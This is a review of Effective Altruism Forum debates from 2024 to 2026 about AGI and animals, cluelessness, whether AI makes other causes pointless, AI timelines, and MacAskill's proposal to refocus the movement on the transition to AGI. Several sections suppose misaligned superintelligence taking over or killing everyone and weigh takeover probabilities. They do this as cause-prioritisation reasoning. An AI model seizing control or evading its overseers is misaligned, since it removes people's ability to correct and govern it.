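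Most of those who disagreed pointed to history, in which technology has made people much richer but has also produced factory farming. Elif Özdemir added that, to an animal, humanity already looks like a superintelligence with the wrong values. Nobody who worries about AI safety expects a more capable system to be kind to humans automatically, so it would be odd to expect powerful humans or their machines to be kind to animals. Özdemir most feared that advanced AI would make today's values permanent.

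Erich Grunewald thought the historical record was less one-sided than that. Attitudes to animals have improved, he argued, but cheaper meat production has outweighed this. He expected that acting on those better attitudes would eventually become easy, because meat can't get much cheaper or tastier but its substitutes can. In one of the week's most popular posts, Hannah McKay warned against assuming that AGI would simply solve the problems with cultivated meat, which is grown from cells.

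Most animals are wild, and neither story about meat has much to do with them. Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist at the charity Wild Animal Initiative, estimated a 30% chance that AGI would go well for animals if it went well for humans, partly because developers would probably align it with something like current human values. Advanced AI might let people reduce suffering in nature for the first time, or spread that suffering by building ecosystems on other planets.

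One reader noticed that a slight majority disagreed in the final results, with votes clustered at "mostly disagree" and "slightly agree" and a gap at "mostly agree". At least one voter, Adam Kruger, switched from slightly agreeing to slightly disagreeing after thinking about factory farming.

Otherwise, the votes are hard to interpret. The announcement included the word "probably", which a footnote in *Announcing* defined as 70%. Michael Dickens, who thought there was about a 70% chance of things going well for animals, wondered whether to vote in the exact middle. Jim Buhler voted "0% agree", which looked the same on the slider as complete confidence in a bad outcome. But Buhler thought nobody can tell whether AGI would go well or badly for animals, so no one should base their priorities on either answer. Tremlett had concluded in 2024 that statements should be unambiguous, but this time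 deliberately left "AGI" and "goes well" undefined, expecting people to argue about them.

The posts were more useful than the vote for deciding what to do. In *Best of*, Tremlett chose five of the 18 posts, including Kankyoku's argument that animal welfare is now part of AI alignment. Kankyoku argued that even someone with only 10% credence in a bad outcome for animals should be thinking about how to reduce it. Dickens wrote a post for every day of the week, including one with a model in which alignment work aimed at animals was only marginally more cost-effective than alignment work in general.

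### Causes as teams

The October 2024 week in particular made some users uncomfortable. One found it somewhat divisive, having spent much of their baby's first birthday arguing with strangers about animals and humans. Another felt uneasy about voting for animals because they saw themselves as a global health person, and regretted having sorted effective altruists into camps.

Jason raised a more practical objection, that Open Philanthropy might respond to a new $50 million trust for animal charities by cutting its own spending on them by almost as much. That could make a debate about dividing large sums less useful than it seemed. Jason suggested asking instead how 100 flexible graduates should divide themselves between direct work, building the movement and earning money to give. Tremlett replied that the dollar figure was meant to make the question precise, after users had found the wording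 of the AI welfare statement confusing.

In January 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord again raised the issue by proposing a debate on whether effective altruists give too little weight to AI arriving later than many expect. Ord thought the movement had made "a full-on bet" on short timelines and was neglecting work that would pay off only if AI took longer. EdoArad liked the subject but worried that people treat debates about the movement's portfolio as zero-sum or tribal, and suggested they could argue about how to spend the next $100,000 on AI safety, which might shift the portfolio. Ord replied that he was criticizing effective altruists in particular, since most citizens and politicians do not neglect long timelines.

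Tremlett seems to have taken some of this into account, since neither later main topic was about dividing money between two cause areas. Users can also run their own debates. In the EA Forum's *DIY Debate Week* (2025), their polls covered AI regulation, AI-generated art and whether EA should elect some of its leaders.

### The cluelessness competition, summer 2026

Both sides of the 2025 debate assumed that people can tell which actions will improve the long-term future. In August 2026 the Forum hosted a week about an argument that they can't.

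Cluelessness is worse than ordinary uncertainty about the future, because it means having no good grounds for saying whether an action's good effects outweigh its bad ones. Some ignorance is harmless. The philosopher Hilary Greaves gives the example of choosing whether to conceive a child on a Tuesday or a Wednesday. Either choice could lead to a future tyrant, but we have no reason to think either is more likely to, so the possibilities cancel out. Saving a life is different, as the commenter JackM explained before the October 2024 debate. It predictably affects how many people will live later, how many animals they will eat and how much carbon they will emit. These effects could be far larger than the life saved, and nobody knows whether they are good or bad overall.

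Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, turned this problem into a general argument. The EA Forum's *CFP*, a call for papers aimed at philosophers, summarises his argument as follows. An impartial altruist has good reason to prefer one action to another only if its expected value, in a broad sense, is higher. People should not make up a precise number, or even a best guess, when they understand the consequences too coarsely to support one. Their understanding of the whole future, including possibilities that nobody has thought of yet, is that coarse. An impartial altruist therefore has no justified verdict about which action does more good.

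This threatens the longtermist case for AI work because that case depends on effects in the far future. Another user, replying to JackM, listed ways such work could backfire. Alignment research might speed up dangerous AI, an AI might faithfully follow human values that turn out to be bad, or humanity might avoid extinction and go on to create something worse. People who work on AI safety to protect those alive today have a separate reason for it. The argument doesn't favour malaria nets either, at least for someone who counts every consequence.

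DiGiovanni objects that choosing one precise probability over its neighbours is arbitrary. The user Arepo responded that every belief is arbitrary if examined closely enough, and that people manage anyway. Arepo saw nothing wrong with using the extra precision if it would help with a decision. DiGiovanni replied that having no reason to do something is a strong argument against it, and that the lack of an obvious alternative does not justify the usual method.

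The grantmaker Macroscopic Ventures funded the prizes, including one of up to $50,000 for a solution or a decisive critique. In *Results*, Aldred and Tremlett (2026) reported 76 entries and three winners.

Elliott Thornley won $2,500 for "Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions". An invented example illustrates part of its argument. Suppose there are two forecasts of the future and no grounds for choosing between them. Action A is worth 10 on the first forecast and 0 on the second, B is worth 0 and 10, and C is worth 4 on both. No action beats another on both forecasts, so by DiGiovanni's argument, no preference among them is justified. But choosing between A and B by coin toss has an expected value of 5 on either forecast, compared with 4 for C. That is a good reason to reject C, so at least some preferences are justified.

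Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, thought this might rule out many options but found the support for the remaining ones very weak. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be the best choice under one forecast and a terrible one under another, where leaving to campaign for a pause would be better.

Magnus Vinding won $1,500 for "Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification". Under the standard rule, one action is preferable to another only if every reasonable forecast agrees, so a single outlier can block a decision. Vinding proposed a score based on each action's range of expected values. The score is the difference between the ranges' midpoints divided by half their combined width. In an invented example, if one action's expected value lies between −10 and 90 and another's between −20 and 40, the first action's score is (40 − 10) / (50 + 30), or about 0.38. That is a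 moderate reason to prefer it, even though the ranges overlap. Clifton found the idea novel but doubted that anyone could say where the ranges begin and end.

A writer using the name Impartial Partially also won $1,500, for "Bottom-up bracketing". Bracketing means setting aside the consequences one is clueless about and basing the decision on the rest. In the bottom-up version, one considers how an action affects each person, ignores the people for whom the effect is unclear, and adds up the effects on the others. DiGiovanni said the essay had made this version more convincing. But a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, so the cluelessness may return when one adds up their interests.

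None of the judges significantly changed their mind, and they did not award the $50,000. Before the competition, Anon324 asked whether it was strange for the jury to include the author under criticism and a co-author. The third judge, Andreas Mogensen, had also written a well-known paper on cluelessness. The judges were well qualified to spot a misunderstanding, but a verdict from neutral philosophers would have been stronger evidence for the argument. Vinding, who had dealt with all three judges before, entered under a pseudonym because blind review seemed fairer. The organisers admitted this had not occurred to them.

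## Does advanced AI make work on other causes pointless? A 2025 exchange

Someone who expects AI to transform the world within ten years may wonder why anyone still works on malaria or factory farming. Albert (2025) raised this question in *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?* Albert argued that if superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is coming and will share our values, it will probably solve these problems itself, so people should put their time and money into AI safety. One user replied that even if AGI were certain to arrive in five years and eradicate every disease, many children would die of malaria before then, and donations could save some of them.

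At an EA conference in the Bay Area, Hayley Clatterbuck and a co-author at Rethink Priorities often heard the idea from people in other fields who had begun to doubt their own work. They heard similar doubts from potential funders. In July 2025 they published a long response on the Forum. They accepted that AI might be the most important cause, and disputed only the stronger claim that it makes work on other causes useless or nearly useless. They considered three versions of that claim.

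### "Aligned AI will solve it"

The optimistic version assumes that superintelligent AI will arrive soon and be aligned. Such an AI could eradicate malaria and end factory farming much more easily than people can, so on this view, anything people do about these problems now is wasted effort.

The authors mainly objected that solving many problems takes more than intelligence. A new invention needs factories, energy and equipment that works with existing systems, and laws or public opinion can keep it out of use. HIV drugs, for example, are already extraordinarily good, and better ones would not prevent the deaths caused by political failures, which an estimate the authors cited put at 14 million between 2025 and 2030.

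They also questioned whether an aligned AI would try to end factory farming. Most people buy factory-farmed meat, so an AI that follows their preferences might just make the farms more efficient, and there could be far more of them.

The authors suggested judging how exposed a project is to AI by asking what kinds of progress it needs (scientific, economic, political or cultural), whether AI is good at each, and whether opponents will have AI too. Meat companies, for example, will use AI to defend factory farming, but nobody will use it to oppose new malaria drugs. By this test, drug development is among the work AI is most likely to take over, while campaigns to change laws and attitudes are less exposed.

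Projects that bring benefits quickly are also fairly safe. One commenter pointed out that insecticide-treated bed nets last about three years, so AI is a reason not to buy them only if it will make them pointless within about four. Some research is more vulnerable. The authors thought that paying people to record foot sores in farmed chickens might stay cheaper for a while, but that sensors could eventually do it.

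A commenter called Michael thought the authors were too pessimistic about alternatives to meat. He argued that AI could save years of research into alternative proteins, and that investors could then pay for many factories at once, perhaps enough to meet demand within a couple of years. Clatterbuck agreed that building the factories was not the main obstacle and called this part of the post's argument "a really weak plank". But she expected social and legal barriers, and doubted that richer consumers would choose lab-grown meat. She was less sure what would happen if it became far cheaper than conventional meat.

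The authors also pointed out that if AI will solve everything, it will solve AI safety too. Albert wanted automated AI labour to solve alignment because he didn't believe human researchers could do it soon. If he is right, much of today's alignment research is as vulnerable as drug development.

### "Misaligned AI will destroy everything"

In the pessimistic version, superintelligent AI will probably be misaligned and will kill everyone, or do something worse. Nothing people achieve for animals or the poor would survive that, so the only work worth doing is preventing it.

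The authors replied that a nuclear war could also wipe out most of what charities have achieved, but that few people think everyone should drop their work to prevent one. AI may well be more dangerous. In his book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 1,000 from nuclear weapons and 1 in 10 from AI. But the authors saw this as a difference of degree. With a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, a project that would otherwise be worth 100 units of benefit is still worth about 90.

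Someone who accepts Ord's figure can use this reply to defend almost every project, but someone who thinks catastrophe is 90% likely can defend little beyond projects that produce their benefits before it happens. A few projects, such as efforts to prevent permanent totalitarianism or a huge expansion of factory farming, become more important because people and animals survive in some of the worst AI futures.

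### "Wait for the dust to settle"

The last version applies whether AI turns out well or badly. It assumes only that AI will change technology, politics and the economy in ways nobody can foresee. Today's plans will not fit that world, so charities should save their resources and decide what to do afterwards.

The authors answered that there is always some case for waiting to learn more, and that this has to be weighed for each project. If work on a cause stops, its experts leave, and there may be nobody left to help when AI arrives. Some knowledge will probably remain useful, such as whether chickens are sentient and what makes them suffer, but plans based on current conditions are less likely to. A study of how to build up healthcare in a poor country is probably useless if AI transforms that country next year, but could be very useful if this takes 20 years.

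They also argued, less convincingly, that if we have no idea whether AI will help or hinder a project, the possibilities cancel out and the current plan is still the best bet. But AI could easily make a project worthless, and there are probably fewer projects whose value it would double.

All three versions rest on the idea that AI is a bottleneck the whole future has to pass through, so only direct work on AI can affect what comes out. The authors doubted that there would be a single bottleneck. In 1951, Bertrand Russell predicted that the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism or a world government, barring something unforeseeable. None of these happened, and conventional weapons and ordinary diplomacy still mattered after the atomic bomb.

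The authors also thought that work on other causes could help the AI transition go well. For example, international arrangements for responding to pandemics might be useful in an AI emergency, and animal advocacy could influence the values that AI systems learn. Direct AI work, however, has sometimes sped up the technology it was meant to make safer.

### Undercut or merely outweighed

The post was about AI undercutting other projects by making their benefit disappear, as a cheap AI-designed vaccine would do to a warehouse full of bed nets. AI can also lower a project's priority by outweighing it. In that case, the nets would still save lives, but the same money would do more good if spent on AI.

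The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*, objected that this left out the main reason for putting AI first, which is that AI is "a big deal". He agreed that AI does not significantly undercut a lot of other work. But he argued that if AI work is almost always more important, it makes little difference how much of the other work's value survives.

Clatterbuck replied that they had wanted a reasonably manageable question. She agreed that the question would not matter if AI always outweighed other projects and never undercut them, but she doubted this was generally true. Shah didn't think it was either, but he claimed that AI work almost always outweighs the rest and saw no strong reason in the post to disbelieve that.

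Clatterbuck then gave two kinds of counterexample. First, some large projects on factory farming or climate change might do enough good to compete with AI work, in areas where AI would not help much. Second, AI could make some other projects more valuable. She suggested that restricting the ingredients for biological weapons is a good bet while few people know how to use them, but a much better one if AI supplies the knowledge. Shah was generally sceptical of the second kind, because he expected few ideas to look substantially better once people took AI into account.

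Shah was right that the post could not show how to divide money between AI and other causes. Its authors had said in a footnote that this question was too big for them to take on. But the post still answers Albert, and it is useful to anyone who has other reasons to stay in global health or animal welfare and wants to know which projects in those fields will last.

### A worked example

Suppose a health programme produces 10 units of benefit a year for 20 years, or 200 in total. Each year there is a 10% chance that AI permanently ends its usefulness. The programme has a 90% chance of surviving the first year, so that year is worth 9 units in expectation. The chance of surviving two years is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the second year is worth 8.1 units. The twentieth year is worth about 1.2. The 20 years add up to about 79 units, or about 40% of the 200.

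A programme that delivered the same 200 units in five years, at 40 a year, would keep about 147 of them, or 74%. If all the benefit came in the twentieth year, only 24 units would remain. The result also depends on timelines. If the annual chance were 5%, the original programme would keep 122 units, or 61%.

| Annual chance that AI ends the benefit | Year by which this has probably happened | Share left if benefits last 3 years | 5 years | 20 years |
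|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 | 51% | 39% | 12% |
| 10% | 7 | 81% | 74% | 40% |
| 5% | 14 | 90% | 86% | 61% |

Forecasts in late 2026 still differ by a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In another of Patel's posts that month, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. Patel's date falls between the top two rows of the table, and Erdil's is close to the bottom row. A charity's work might remain useful for years after AI reaches either milestone.

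In this example, undercutting affects the decision only if the same money would produce between 79 and 200 units when spent on AI safety. If it would produce 100, the health programme is the better choice when it is worth 200 units, but the worse one if AI has cut its value to 79. If AI safety would produce 1,000 units, it is the better choice either way, which was Shah's point. If it would produce only 50, the health programme is better either way.

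Another commenter suggested that the authors should have considered the more moderate claim that AI reduces the value of other work by 50% to 90%. The example falls within that range. Clatterbuck accepted that AI "can take chunks out of the expected value of lots of projects", but didn't want to apply the same discount to all of them, because AI might also make some problems worse, which would make work on them more valuable. The calculation doesn't account for that possibility.

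One commenter said that AI could increase both nuclear and pandemic risks, but that funding for existential risks other than AI had fallen dramatically, while global health and animal welfare had kept their funding. This suggests that AI had mostly displaced the causes closest to it. Clatterbuck thought this pattern might show the danger of setting priorities by broad cause area. If funders put all existential risks in one budget and hold it steady, every extra dollar for AI comes from work on the others.

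A different commenter worried that people would read the post as permission to make small changes to what they were already doing. The commenter thought that whether a job is still useful is the wrong question, because another job might do much more good. Clatterbuck acknowledged the risk and said that working out which causes remain important on short timelines would be a good project for the very near future.

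That November, Clatterbuck, Moss and colleagues (2025) asked Forum users in *Cause prio cruxes in 2026?* what they would need to know before giving away $20 million. Tremlett put forward Kevin Xia's answer in the January 2026 call for debate topics, and it led to the debate week on AGI and animals.

### Ord on hedging and betting

In the same call for topics, Ord complained that effective altruists were betting on short timelines when they should be hedging. Hedging here means giving the early arrival of AI somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because people would be least prepared for it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that transformative AI arrives within five years. A movement with 100 researchers might hedge by assigning 50 to work that would produce results in that time. Assigning 95 would be a bet, since almost nobody would be preparing for the other 70%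 of cases.

EdoArad replied to Ord with a worry about tribalism. Dylan Richardson replied that the typical effective altruist's timelines were about right and that only certain organisations and individuals had gone to extremes. Ord answered that the movement could have the right median estimate and still do too little for the half of cases in which AI takes longer. Richardson agreed but expected Ord's wording to start another argument about dates.

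Ord made the case at greater length in an essay later in 2026, arguing that people should have "broad timelines", a wide spread of possible dates, because experts disagree and many are very unsure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known advocate of short timelines, had a median of 2030 for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave a 10% chance of it arriving after 2050. Ord's own median for transformative AI was 2038, which he repeated in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July.

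The essay gave the example of a book, which takes about five years to have much influence. Ord put the chance of transformative AI arriving before then at about 1 in 5, so the book would keep about 80% of its expected value. He guessed that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI. He thought the same reasoning favoured founding research fields and training students.

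By then Ord was less sure that the movement was making a bet. He saw many more appeals for work on very short timelines than on long ones, but said it was hard to know how the work itself was divided. Nobody in these discussions had counted how much work went to each, so the January accusation remains plausible but unproven.

One commenter accepted the broad distribution of timelines but still thought most people should focus on short ones. The commenter argued that if AI comes soon, the danger is greater and people can target their work better because less will have changed. In the commenter's view, work aimed at short timelines would also usually be useful on longer ones, more often than the reverse. Another commenter said people were not hedging well against early AI, because they were doing too much alignment research and not enough to delay the technology.

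The first commenter's case depends on leverage, or how much difference extra resources make if a given timeline turns out to be right. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives a reason to doubt that leverage is higher on short timelines. The AI safety community will be fairly rich because of its investments in AI companies, but if AI research is automated soon, the community probably won't have time to spend most of that money effectively. Slow research might also be worth more on short timelines than it seems. According to *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, AI systems can take over an unfinished line of research, and people who already understand that research well can direct them better.

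Commenting on a related post, Ord considered how this uncertainty should affect the way work is divided among topics. If there is a 50% chance that AI will later do far more work on a topic than people can do now, work on that topic today loses about half its expected value. It can still be the best option, because the best project in one field is often more than twice as good as the best in another. If the value of an additional hour on a topic is inversely proportional to the hours already spent on it, the topic should get half as much work as an equally important one that AI won't take over. At a 90% chance it should get a tenth as much, though Ord found it hard to be that confident about many topics.

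## Should effective altruism be mainly about AI? MacAskill's 2025 proposal and the replies

Clatterbuck and Shah disagreed about how much AI matters to the choice between projects. AI safety now has its own funders, fellowships and student groups, which raises the related question of what effective altruism itself should be about. William MacAskill proposed an answer on the Forum in October 2025, after two of the movement's central organisations had given different ones.

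### CEA stays general and 80,000 Hours specialises

CEA later disclosed that its board had been open to a change of strategy when it was looking for a new chief executive. Zachary Robinson, whom it hired, kept the existing strategy. In *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA*, Robinson (2024) committed the organisation to promoting four principles ahead of any one cause: scope sensitivity (a thousand lives matter far more than ten), a scout mindset (looking for the truth instead of defending one's own ideas), impartiality, and a recognition of tradeoffs.

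Robinson mainly argued that people who share principles can change causes when the world changes. He thought a community devoted only to making AI safe would be worse at handling other problems that new technology might bring, such as how to govern a world with AGI. He also drew on his own experience. A friend had tried for years to interest him in AI safety, but he was persuaded only after joining Open Philanthropy and talking for many hours with people who shared his values but had different priorities.

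CEA's principles-first approach allowed some causes to get more attention than others. At CEA's main conferences in 2023, a third of the main-stage content cut across causes. Of the rest, 64% was about existential risk, 21% about global health and 15% about animals. Robinson expected AI safety to keep getting the most attention, partly because most of CEA's money came from the Open Philanthropy team that works on global catastrophic risks. He thought it would probably be wrong to spend that team's grants on a conference purely about animal welfare. He also did not want CEA to copy the preferences of the wider community, because he saw the community as "CEA's team, not its customers". One commenter complained that CEA had stated the same principles for years, and another that "principles-first" was just a new name for being neutral between causes.

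In March 2025, by contrast, Bowerman wrote on the Forum that AGI by 2030 was plausible and that 80,000 Hours would now concentrate on helping people make its arrival go well (*80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, 2025). The version on the organisation's website, *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80,000 Hours, 2025), has the looser forecast "within the next decade".

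AI had topped 80,000 Hours' list of problems since 2016, but the organisation had kept publishing about many others. Now it would write almost nothing new on subjects unrelated to AGI, set a higher bar for listing unrelated roles on its job board, and do less to build the EA community. Old articles would stay online. The organisation still didn't think everyone should work on AI.

A user called Rocky found the new direction exciting but wanted it to have a separate name, because smaller careers services could not quickly replace 13 years of trust and search rankings. Rocky added that if AGI was five years away, the world needed nuclear and pandemic experts doing their best work now, whether or not they believed the forecast. Someone from 80,000 Hours replied that a separate site was still possible, but that they first had to decide what to do with their existing staff and website, and that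 the website did not reflect how urgent they thought AI was.

Robinson's chief of staff said CEA would try to fill some of the gaps. In its own strategy, published at about the same time, CEA again chose a principles-first approach "rather than becoming an AI org".

The community organiser Matt Reardon saw the 80,000 Hours decision as part of a wider trend. In "The Soul of EA is in Trouble", published later in 2025, he described people who used to call themselves effective altruists but now called themselves only AI safety people. They thought EA had pointed them to the right problem and had nothing more to teach them. Reardon worried that their organisations were playing down what they really cared about in order to recruit impressive people and gain influence to use later. He compared this to a young idealist who goes into politics, keeps compromising and ends up voting with the party.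 More than once he had met someone who had finished a popular AI safety course but seemed not to have heard of existential risk.

The essay also describes a retreat where only three or four of about 25 people were vegetarian or vegan, when Reardon would once have expected about 70%. But he says the scene is partly fictional, so it illustrates his worry but isn't evidence for it. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours agreed that some signs were concerning, but had also met AI safety people willing to question the prevailing view of what to do.

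### MacAskill's three futures

*Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025) began as a memo for that year's Meta Coordination Forum, the meeting of EA leaders. It describes three possible futures for the movement. In one, EA fades away, having helped people notice the importance of AI about ten years early. MacAskill had heard this view mostly from people who work on AI safety and governance. In another, EA returns to global health, animal welfare and effective giving. He preferred a third, in which EA works to make the whole transition to a world with AGI go well, as a major focus but "far from the only focus".

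Much of that task lies outside AI safety as people usually understand it. Even if engineers can build AI systems that reliably do what their owners want, an owner could use them to seize power, or the systems themselves might deserve moral concern. MacAskill lists the five existing areas (global health, factory farming, AI safety, biological risks and work on the movement itself) and eleven new ones.

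| Proposed area | What it is about |
|---|---|
| AI character | How AI systems should behave, such as whether they should only follow instructions or have virtues of their own |
| AI welfare | Whether AI systems have interests that matter, and how to treat them |
| Rights of AIs | What economic and political rights AI systems should have, if any |
| Persuasion and epistemic disruption | AI that manipulates people or makes it harder to tell what is true |
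| AI for reasoning and coordination | Using AI to make better decisions and agreements |
| Human coups | Small groups using AI to take power |
| Preserving democracy | Keeping democratic institutions working as AI changes society |
| Gradual disempowerment | People losing influence little by little, without a sudden takeover |
| Space governance | Who may claim and settle the rest of the solar system and beyond |
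| S-risks | Futures that contain suffering on a vast scale |
| Macrostrategy | How all these questions fit together |

He also suggested, as rough figures, that at least 30% of the teaching in EA courses should cover areas other than AI safety, biological risks, animals and global health, and that about half of public debate online should be about the transition to a world with AGI. He proposed that about 15% of people should work mainly on the new areas, rising to 30% or more over time, and that at least half should keep in mind that they might switch to one within a few years.

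The 30% and the 15% do not include AI safety, but most of the new areas are about AI. In 2024, 42% of people in EA work were already working on AI risks. If the additional 15% came mainly from other causes, more than half of the movement's workers would be working on AI in some form.

### Why these areas, and why EA

MacAskill mainly argued that the new areas are roughly as important as AI safety, perhaps more so, and have far fewer people working on them. Someone who wants to work on technical safety can choose from several fellowships and might start on about $1 million a year, including shares, at an AI company. Almost nothing comparable exists for someone who wants to prevent an AI-assisted coup. He also thought these areas suited effective altruists, who are used to taking odd-sounding problems seriously and changing their minds.

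MacAskill's second argument concerned the health of EA itself. He thought the movement was intellectually adrift, with the Forum "pretty underwhelming nowadays", and that a set of difficult new questions would attract good thinkers again. The user cb was suspicious of this argument because it seemed to start from the idea that EA was in trouble and needed something to do. In cb's view, the only reason to care about EA is that it helps people do good.

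MacAskill also wanted the movement to put more effort into its culture, meaning how well it turns money and work into results. In a footnote he borrowed a formula that economists use for the output of an economy:

V = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here V is the good that EA does, K is its money, L is its labour, and A is its culture, institutions and knowledge. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much money matters compared with labour. If α is 0.4, A is 1, and the movement has 100 units each of money and labour, it produces 100 units of good. One more unit of money adds about 0.4, and a 10% improvement in A adds 10. If money and labour both triple, another unit of money still adds about 0.4, but the same improvement in A adds 30. MacAskill expected donations to rise by billions of dollars as AI companies became more valuable, which in this model makes improving EA's culture more valuable.

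The model assumes that culture (A) multiplies everything else, but nobody knows how to measure it. MacAskill accepted that metrics don't help much with this kind of work. Without a good measure, it is hard to check whether a culture has improved or only changed in a way its leaders like.

He applied the argument about neglect to universities, where AI safety groups were often replacing EA groups. A typical member is about 20 and needs three years before contributing much to AI safety, so someone joining in 2025 would start to help in 2028 at the earliest, which is too late if AGI comes very soon. MacAskill therefore thought the switch was probably a mistake, although he conceded that AI safety groups were benefiting from a surge of interest that an EA group would miss. But cb, who had seen both kinds of group at university, found the AI safety group much more exciting and serious, and said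 the EA group had attracted people who wanted to "pontificate about ideas". When asked, cb added that the AI safety group's first leaders had come from EA.

### The "PR mentality"

MacAskill accused the core of the movement of adopting a "PR mentality" after the FTX collapse, asking what is good for EA's brand instead of what is true and important. He thought this had failed even as public relations, since its main effect was that people wrote less online and outsiders concluded that the movement was dying. By 2025 EA had annoyed the left with its billionaires, the right with its support for a Californian AI safety bill, and the technology industry with the brief firing of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. MacAskill found this liberating, because if EA would be controversial whatever it did, a bit more controversy would do little harm.

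This was a popular part of the post. Rutger Bregman, the Dutch historian who founded the School for Moral Ambition, sent MacAskill a message agreeing that the lessons of FTX were "moral and practical", not about publicity. The user zdgroff had put effective altruism back into their Twitter profile, partly because of the post, and thought many people who call themselves only "EA adjacent" were being farcical.

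David Moss of Rethink Priorities, who surveys public attitudes, thought MacAskill had conflated the corrosive practice of suppressing unpopular ideas with the useful one of checking how people understand a phrase. Moss thought EA did too little of this checking. If someone hears "extinction from AI" and thinks of jobs disappearing, the speaker has failed to communicate, however honest they were. MacAskill agreed. A newcomer mentioned having found EA through its publicity, which is weak evidence against the claim that the publicity had achieved nothing.

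### Few people could start now

Many of the proposed areas barely exist as fields. Cb agreed that they might be as important as AI safety but thought they were much harder to work on, because there are few mentors and it takes a long time to find out whether an idea is any good. A newcomer could easily achieve nothing or push a young field in a bad direction. Cb also argued that the few people suited to such confusing work would be very good at AI safety, which would lose them if they moved. Cb suspected that effective altruists overrate speculative, philosophical work because they enjoy it.

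MacAskill had conceded much of this in the post. He expected a period when many people would discuss the new areas, a few would build organisations, and most would do something else until there were jobs to move into, as happened with AI risk around 2014. Cb's advice to consider switching in three or four years was not very different. Money did not seem to be the main constraint. Eli Rose of Open Philanthropy wrote that the funder was open to supporting work in more of these areas than it received applications for.

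Raymond D, who researches gradual disempowerment, had a different worry about the people who would enter these fields. Effective altruists tend to think about individuals and adding up consequences, which can be a poor way to understand how power shifts from people to institutions. Raymond D would not press a button that doubled the number of people in these fields if the newcomers all thought that way.

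Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher, wrote the most pessimistic reply. Dai thought that some of the problems could not be solved without pausing AI development for decades. For example, people may need to understand consciousness to know whether an AI can suffer. Dai feared that people who built careers on these problems would come to believe in their own solutions and then resist a pause.

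MacAskill favoured slowing AI down once it reaches human level, but thought that short delays would bring most of the benefit. If each doubling of the time available brings the same benefit, stretching a period of rapid AI progress from six months to a year is worth as much as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and is far easier.

Dai doubted that the benefit levels off so soon, because several problems may all have to be solved. Dai gave a formula, 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10), that can be read as the chance of solving one problem with x years of pause. The chance is 50% with no pause, 75% after ten years and 88% after twenty, so the second decade helps half as much as the first. If four such problems must all be solved, the chances are about 6%, 32% and 59%, and the second decade helps slightly more than the first. Who is right depends on how many of the problems must be solved, which neither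 of them tried to establish. In April 2026 Michael Dickens joined the thread to ask why, if MacAskill wanted a pause at human level, preparing for one wasn't near the top of his list.

### If an AI takeover is likely

MacAskill admitted that his case would look weak to someone who thinks AI will very probably take over, since preventing a takeover might seem to be all that matters. Toby Ord replied that the case needn't look weak even to that person. Suppose there is a 90% chance of a takeover and, if humanity avoids one, a 90% chance that it wastes most of the future's value. The chance of a very good future is then 10% of 10%, or 1%. Completely solving either problem would raise that chance to 10%, while halving both risks to 45% would raise it to 55% of 55%, or about 30%.

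MacAskill had imagined someone who expects the future to lose only half its value if takeover is avoided. For that person, the expected value of the future starts at 5% of the best possible future. Eliminating the risk of takeover would raise it to 50%. Halving both that risk and the loss expected without a takeover would raise it to 41%, but he thought this would probably be easier.

Neither comparison holds the amount of effort fixed. One way to do that is to assume that halving either problem always takes the same effort, and that the movement can manage two halvings. It could then halve the takeover risk twice, from 90% to 22.5%, or halve each problem once.

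| Share of value lost even without a takeover | Expected value now | Two halvings of takeover risk | One halving of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (Ord's example) | 1% | 8% | 30% |
| 50% (MacAskill's example) | 5% | 39% | 41% |
| 10% | 9% | 70% | 52% |

The best choice changes across the rows even though the risk of takeover is the same in all of them. The argument therefore depends at least as much on how good the future would be if people avoided a takeover, so a high estimate of takeover risk does not settle it.

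The user RobertM, who works at Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, held a view close to the one in the bottom row. RobertM expected superintelligence to take control of events out of human hands "whether for good or ill", and argued that a friendly one would handle democracy and space governance better than people can, while an unfriendly one would make earlier work on them irrelevant. RobertM therefore saw most of the list as useful only where it helps to produce a friendly superintelligence. The user calebp answered that additional work on democracy, persuasion and coups was probably worth more than additional alignment research, because people also have to get through the period before superintelligence.

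Yarrow Bouchard rejected the premise and put the chance of AGI within seven years at well below 0.1%. Another user pointed out that the best score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, had risen from under 10% to 29% during 2025. Bouchard replied that even 95% would be a sign of progress, not proof of AGI. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8%, according to the test makers' results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Bouchard's point about what the test measures still holds, but an estimate well below 0.1% now looks badly overconfident.

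### Where this leaves global health and animals

Nick Laing, who counted global health posts a few months later, wrote the top comment, with 94 karma. Laing liked the idea of preparing for a world with AGI but thought MacAskill should judge the movement by what it does as well as by its ideas. GiveWell had just raised a record $310 million from donors other than Open Philanthropy, and campaigns against factory farming were making impressive progress. Most of the biggest charities are over 50 years old. Laing worried that people who have spent years building skills and contacts in one field might give up what they have fought for if they keep hearing about the next big thing.

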